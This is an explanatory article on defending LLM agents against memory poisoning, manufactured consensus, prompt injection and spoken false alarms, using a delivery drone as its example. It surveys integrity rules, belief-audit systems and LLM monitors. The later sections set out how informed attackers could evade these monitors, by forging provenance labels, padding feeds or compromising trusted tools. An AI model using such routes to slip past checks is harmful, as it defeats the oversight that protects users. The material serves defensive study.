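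In their voluntary guidance, the agencies also recommend limiting what AI can control without a human in the loop, setting safe operating bounds, and making sure that equipment can return to conventional automation or manual control. They prefer designs that send data out to the AI system without giving it a permanent connection back in. They acknowledge that the manual fallback is weaker if people rely on AI, because they may lose the skills to run the equipment themselves.

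In May 2026 CISA and agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance followed it with *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which covers agents in general. According to *How to Secure AI Agent Access to Operational Technology*, by the security vendor Zentera, the guidance's main recommendations are to start with low-risk uses, avoid broad access, give each agent its own identity and record what it does. The first two apply least privilege to the choice of where to use an agent.

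### When the attacker wants the machine to stop

Most of these defences end by stopping something, which is what some attackers want. In the semantic denial-of-service experiment, a false spoken warning of only a few words was enough to halt a robot.

Making the machine less willing to stop is rarely the answer. An operator who wants to minimise expected losses should stop when

p × D > S

where p is the chance that the danger is real, D is the damage from continuing and S is the cost of stopping. If a collision would cost £100,000 and a missed delivery £50, the drone should stop whenever the chance of a collision is above 0.05%, or one in 2,000. Almost all of its stops could be false alarms and the rule would still be right. An attacker can exploit this because a warning needs very little credibility to work. It is safer to reduce S, so that each false alarm achieves less.

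Tadj's factory shows that this is sometimes possible. The attacker made the system reject the energy meter for the rest of the run by grossly falsifying its readings for half an hour. The factory kept working, and the penalty rose by only 3.4%, compared with 14% when the system had no defence, because the other sensors and the prediction software could estimate energy use well enough.

Stopping a whole plant can cost much more. Lanotte and colleagues note that engineers weigh the damage from an attack against the cost of a shutdown, and sometimes keep a plant running while it is under attack. The time available also matters, since in their examples a chemical reactor may rupture within minutes, but destroying centrifuges takes days.

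Lotto, Brighente and Conti (2026), in *Safety-Aware Zero Trust Enforcement for IoT and Cyber-Physical Systems*, argue that a defence should count the physical harm it might cause itself. Disconnecting a suspicious device can also remove measurements or controls that keep the process stable. They describe five modes, which could work like this on the drone:

- **Full:** the drone flies normally.
- **Guarded:** the model can choose only slow flight on known routes.
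- **Observation-only:** the model can report what the sensors show but can't send flight commands.
- **Safe-local:** the flight controller takes the drone to a landing site chosen in advance.
- **Isolated:** the drone accepts only protected recovery commands.

The strictest mode isn't always the safest. Isolation may be right for a drone on the ground, but one in the air still needs a way to land. Lotto and colleagues tried their approach on a simulated power grid and found that restricting commands could itself cause physical problems. They don't claim that the approach always makes a system safer or improves control.

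An operator also has to decide when the machine can resume. Waiting longer increases the damage from each false alarm, but resuming too soon may let the attacker back in. When Tadj's software reconnected the energy meter as soon as its readings looked normal, a persistent attack raised the penalty by 11%, compared with 9% when the meter stayed disconnected.

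## Can a defence check what an LLM has come to believe?

A delivery drone can stay within its speed and position limits and still leave a parcel at the wrong house because its language model believes that the customer has moved. A defence against this has to examine the belief or restrict its effects. The defence can check four things, and a message may pass one check but fail another.

| Check | What it asks | Example for the drone |
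|---|---|---|
| Truth | Is the statement accurate? | Did a removal van stop outside number 12? |
| Origin | Who supplied it? | Did the report come from the customer's account or the public message line? |
| Independence | Do separate reports rest on separate observations? | Did three agents see the van, or did they all read one message? |
| Support | Does the evidence establish the conclusion? | Does a van outside a house mean that the customer has moved? |

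### Three agents and one removal van

Suppose the delivery company has three agents, one to read messages, one to keep customer records and one to plan routes. The first receives the neighbour's true but misleading report of a removal van outside number 12 and forwards it to the other two. All three conclude that the customer has moved.

A truth check finds nothing wrong. A majority vote makes matters worse, because the company now has a unanimous decision that looks like confirmation. Voting reduces errors only if the voters make their mistakes separately. If each agent is independently wrong 20% of the time, the chance that at least two of the three are wrong is

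3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

If all three agents rely on one message and misread it in the same way, their vote is wrong 20% of the time, the same rate as for a single agent.

An independence check would count one source instead of three, but that wouldn't be enough. If three neighbours had each seen the van, their reports would be independent and true, but the customer would still live at number 12. Only a support check tests whether seeing the van is good evidence that the customer has moved.

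*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "manufactured consensus" for this kind of false agreement when someone creates it deliberately. In the paper's example, a seller's agents keep bidding in an online auction, and a buyer infers that the item must be valuable, although nobody has provided new evidence about it.

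### Biba's integrity rule

Origin is the easiest of the four to check automatically, because software can label text by its source, as in the payroll example. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), which Kenneth Biba wrote for the US Air Force, shows how to use such labels. It gives every program and piece of data an integrity level, and aims to stop low-integrity data from altering high-integrity data, even indirectly. The report compares direct sabotage to an attack with a knife and indirect sabotage to poison in food.

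One version, the low-water mark policy, has two rules:

After a program reads data: program's new level = min(program's level, data's level)

A program may change data only if: data's level ≤ program's level

A program's level is never higher than that of the least trustworthy thing it has read, and the program can't change anything above its own level. Biba proved that under these rules information can never move from lower-level data to higher-level data, however many programs it passes through.

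On the drone, signed delivery orders might have level 3, the drone's own measurements level 2 and strangers' words level 1. The model starts a flight at level 3 and drops to level 1 when it reads the false address on the board beside the gate. It can still save a level 1 note about the address, but it can't change the delivery order. On the next flight, reading that note lowers the model to level 1 again, so it still can't change the order.

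Recent agent designs apply the same idea. In *ClawMMU* (2026), a memory derived from several sources takes the lowest authority among them, and only the owner can raise it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) applies the rule to actions, so a model that has read untrusted data may not authorise a high-integrity action.

The rule doesn't depend on whether a statement is true, so it restricts a helpful stranger as much as a liar. If a neighbour correctly reports that the customer's gate is broken, that report can't change the delivery order either. MITRE's report says that the low-water mark policy has "rather disagreeable behavior". A program that reads one piece of low-level data may lose permission to change the files it needs, and the only remedy is to restart it. The report also considers allowing the change and lowering the level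 of the altered data, but then everything tends to sink to the lowest level, and improper changes become visible but are not prevented.

### Memories that hide their origin

An agent can unintentionally obscure where a memory came from. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a planted instruction on a web page and saves it in its own words. The memory then looks like something the agent learned for itself, as the drone's note of the false address did.

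Untrusted text can also seem credible if a trusted tool repeats it, or if an attacker plants several copies that seem to confirm one another. Louck's defence labels text with its origin when the agent first stores it, and applies the same label to anything derived from that text. An important action that depends on an untrusted memory goes ahead only if two independent trusted sources confirm the crucial detail, such as the payee, or if the user approves that exact action.

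In tests on eight models, undefended agents carried out 84% of direct attacks and 68% of attacks that disguised the text's origin. A defence that scored the content of memories stopped all the direct attacks but none of the disguised ones. A defence that tracked how each memory was derived let through 47% of the disguised attacks. Louck's defence stopped all 192 attempts of each type. This result follows largely from the defence's rule, because the simulated attackers couldn't falsify the origin labels.

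The confirmation route restores some useful learning. Without it, the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed fell from 96% to 77%. Even with it, a legitimate action based on a single unconfirmed outside source has to wait for the user. The defence controls only actions, so untrusted memories could still bias the agents' answers. This bias remained high under every defence in the study.

An agent could also test what it learns. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that forms rules about its surroundings but can't use them until they pass further tests. For example, if one batch of a compound breaks down at 90°C, the agent must later see the same result with a different batch before a rule about that compound can guide its decisions. Counterexamples narrow a rule or stop the agent from using it. In a simulated household, the agent's success rate was 66%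 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 76% with GPT-5.4, compared with 43% and 45% for a matched system that learned no rules.

EvoBelief is a learning method and does not protect against an attacker who can stage the tests. It would suit a drone learning that a gate sticks, because the drone can try the gate again. A false address is harder to test, since the drone may count a delivery to the wrong house as a success.

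### Grounded Monitor: separating support from assumption

Hu and colleagues, who used Generative Montage to arrange true posts so that they suggested rumours, also built Grounded Monitor, which checks whether posts support a claim. It uses GPT-4.1-mini to compare each post with the claim and give the post one of four labels. The examples below concern the claim that several attackers coordinated the 2014 shooting in Ottawa.

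| Label | Meaning | Example post |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | The post would establish the claim if it were accurate | Police confirm that several attackers worked together |
| Abductive | The post makes the claim plausible, but another assumption is needed | Shots were heard at two places within minutes |
| Undermines | The post is evidence against the claim | Police conclude that one gunman acted alone |
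| Irrelevant | The post has no bearing on the claim | Officials tell residents to stay indoors |

A conventional program, the symbolic part of the monitor, then withdraws every assumption that came from an abductive post and checks whether anything still supports the claim. The posts themselves stay in the feed. The program also calculates how strongly the feed promotes the claim:

promotion = (grounds + abductive − undermines) / (half the number of posts, rounded up)

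It limits the result to between 0 and 1, and raises an alarm if promotion is at least 0.5 and no post has the "grounds" label. In a feed of seven posts, four abductive and three irrelevant, promotion is 4/4 = 1, which raises the alarm. The model judging the claim then receives a warning that the posts are merely consistent with the claim.

The symbolic part does little in this experiment because there is only one claim and no chain of assumptions, so withdrawing the assumptions amounts to checking whether any post has the "grounds" label. It could do more in a long conversation, where one conclusion becomes the premise of another. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system in which a program records what every claim depends on. If someone retracts a claim, the program finds every conclusion that has lost its support. If the drone's operator learned that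 the board beside the gate was false, they could use such a record to find the notes and plans that depended on it.

### What the gain in accuracy means

Hu and colleagues tested the monitor on 158 rumours and 80 true claims, using four models from the Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 families. A decision counted as correct if the model accepted a true claim or declined to accept a rumour. Accuracy rose by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points with the original names, and by 5.6 to 13.7 points when they replaced the names with invented ones and generated new posts.

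Some of that gain may come from caution alone. Unlike in the baseline test, the models with the monitor could answer "uncertain", and they were warned to choose it over "true" if the claim had only abductive support. The experiment didn't test the extra answer without the warning. A model that never accepted any claim would have been right about all 158 rumours and scored 158/238 = 66.4%. With the monitor and the invented names, the four models scored between 68.3% and 76.8%, and all four scored lower with the original names.

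The false alarm rate also depends on which feeds are used for comparison. The alarm went off for 91.1% of the misleading feeds and 4.4% of feeds that listed ordinary reports in chronological order. But the ordinary feeds had not been written to promote the claim, so they would rarely trigger the alarm whether or not they supported it.

Feeds that promoted true claims are a harder test. Hu and colleagues built these with the same method as the misleading feeds, and the classifier found direct support in only 38.8%. The other 61.2% had no "grounds" post to prevent an alarm, and average promotion was 0.89, so most of them probably triggered one. Some of those warnings may have been fair, because the monitor checks whether the feed supports a claim, not whether the claim is true as the experiment's scoring does, and a feed can contain a true claim without establishing it.

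Other warnings would be mistaken because the monitor judges posts one at a time. For example, one message might say that the customer lives in the only blue house on the street, and another that number 9 is the only blue house. Together they establish the address, but the monitor would label both abductive. The classifier found direct support for only two of the eight true claims that required interpretation, such as a report that a plane had descended rapidly, and for 40.3% of simpler factual claims.

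Hu and colleagues suggest a monitor that lists the premises a conclusion needs, links each to its source and checks every step between them. They haven't built it yet.

### Warning the model about intent

Wan and colleagues developed Deceptive Intent Shielding (DIS) after their MISBELIEF tests, in which invented evidence persuaded models of false claims. In DIS, an analyst LLM first reads the evidence and describes the apparent intent behind it, such as misleading framing. The software then puts this description ahead of the evidence in the target model's input.

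The warnings reduced the models' belief ratings by an average of 8.4% to 40.9%, depending on the models involved. With the invented evidence present, GPT-5's rating of the hardest claims fell from 3.91 out of 5 to 2.81 when GPT-4.1 was the analyst, but only to 3.51 when Qwen2.5-72B was. GPT-4.1 may have recognised the deception more easily because it had also written the evidence, but a defender usually won't know which model an attacker used.

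Wan and colleagues tried to show that intent is detectable by asking GPT-5 whether each piece of evidence supported or opposed the claim, and it identified about 99% as supportive. But honest evidence also supports claims, so this doesn't show that a model can recognise deceit. The main experiments used only deceptive evidence, so a warning that made models doubt everything would also have done well. That warning would have made the drone ignore a customer who really had moved.

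### Auditable belief updates

In October 2026 Li and colleagues proposed combining several of these checks in a system called EB-MAS, short for Explicit Belief Multi-Agent System. It keeps an agent's beliefs in a record outside the model. Each entry states how strongly the agent holds the belief, how uncertain it is, what evidence supports it, how reliable the source is and how open the belief is to manipulation. A change then has three stages:

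1. **Propose:** an LLM extracts a claim and its evidence from a message and suggests a change to the record.
2. **Verify:** the system traces each source to its origin, which Li and colleagues call a provenance root. Sources with the same root count as shared evidence.
3. **Commit:** fixed rules accept the change, reduce it, hold it for further checks or reject it.

The largest change that the rules allow is

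B = η × Q × (1 − u) × (1 − r)

Here Q is the quality of the evidence, u is the uncertainty of the existing belief, r measures signs of manipulation such as false urgency, and η sets the scale. If η is 1, Q is 0.5, u is 0.4 and r is 0.6, the belief can change by at most 0.12. One message could raise its strength from 0.20 to 0.32, but not to 0.80. Five such messages could still raise it to 0.80, so another check compares the total change with all the evidence so far.

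Oddly, the formula allows the smallest changes when the system is most uncertain, which is when new evidence would normally matter most.

Li and colleagues tested a prototype of EB-MAS over four rounds of updates with GPT-4o-mini. The undefended agent accepted 74 of 240 unsafe changes, while EB-MAS accepted none and blocked none of the 219 legitimate changes that the agent had authorised. Without its checks on shared sources and accumulated change, EB-MAS also accepted 74 unsafe changes, so those two checks together accounted for the whole benefit. Li and colleagues removed both checks at once, so the separate effect of each is unknown. They had also built the attacks around shared sources and gradual change, the patterns these checks look for.

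In a simpler test of 400 attacks involving tools and memory, EB-MAS and a plain list of trusted tools each stopped every attack, so the company could reasonably try the list first.

### Attackers who know the defence

As with defences against prompt injection, testing these checks against fixed attacks gives little evidence of how well they would work against an attacker who knew about them and could adapt.

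| Defence | What it checks | A possible response | Tested against informed attackers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louck's memory rule | Origin and independence | Take over trusted sources, or get text a trusted label | Partly |
| Grounded Monitor | Support | State the false claim outright, or add irrelevant posts | No |
| DIS | Apparent intent | Rewrite the evidence until the warning becomes mild | No |
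| EB-MAS | Origin, independence and support | Forge the record of where messages came from | No |

Louck tested attackers who knew the rule and put forged confirmations in untrusted text, and all of them failed. But these attacks were fairly weak, succeeding 22% of the time even with no defence, compared with 44% for blatant ones. A better attacker would target the labels, or look for two trusted sources that copy from the same database. Louck acknowledges that a compromised trusted tool is the main remaining risk.

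Grounded Monitor has a more basic gap. Its "grounds" label depends on what a post would establish if it were accurate, so a forged police statement asserting the claim would prevent the alarm. The attacker would have to lie, which a truth or origin check might catch, so the monitor needs at least one of those checks alongside it.

An attacker could pad a feed without lying. In the feed with four abductive posts and three irrelevant ones, ten more irrelevant posts would lower promotion to 4/9 = 0.44 and prevent the alarm. But the padding might also weaken the deception. In one test with GPT-4.1-mini, acceptance of rumours was highest for feeds of intermediate length, although those feeds also differed in content.

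### When the checker is also an LLM

A checker that uses an LLM can make the same mistake as the model it protects. When GPT-5 wrote its own DIS warnings, they reversed only about a quarter of the increase in its belief in the hardest claims. The result was similar when Qwen2.5-72B wrote its own.

Louck also tested LLM judges for detecting malicious memories. In one experiment, the GPT-5-chat judge flagged nothing, while the Claude Opus 4.1 judge stopped every attack. In another, across three models, no threshold separated disguised attacks from legitimate memories. The strictest threshold blocked all of both, and the strictest one that allowed every legitimate action also let through 25.9% of the attacks.

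Fixed rules avoid this weakness only if they are given the right information. EB-MAS uses an LLM to extract claims and evidence before applying its rules. Louck's rule reaches its decision without an LLM, but it does not test whether the agent's beliefs are justified.

Asking the model a narrower question may help, because GPT-4.1-mini seems much harder to mislead when it doesn't have to judge the whole story. It accepted 72.7% of the rumours in the main Generative Montage experiment, where it read whole feeds. As Grounded Monitor's classifier, it judged posts one at a time and found direct support in only 6.3% of the misleading feeds. The comparison is imperfect because the two experiments used different sets of rumours, and the classifier's strict definition of support also made it miss evidence for true claims. The classifier still reads text that the attacker wrote, so a post could contain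 instructions aimed at it. Hu and colleagues didn't test this.
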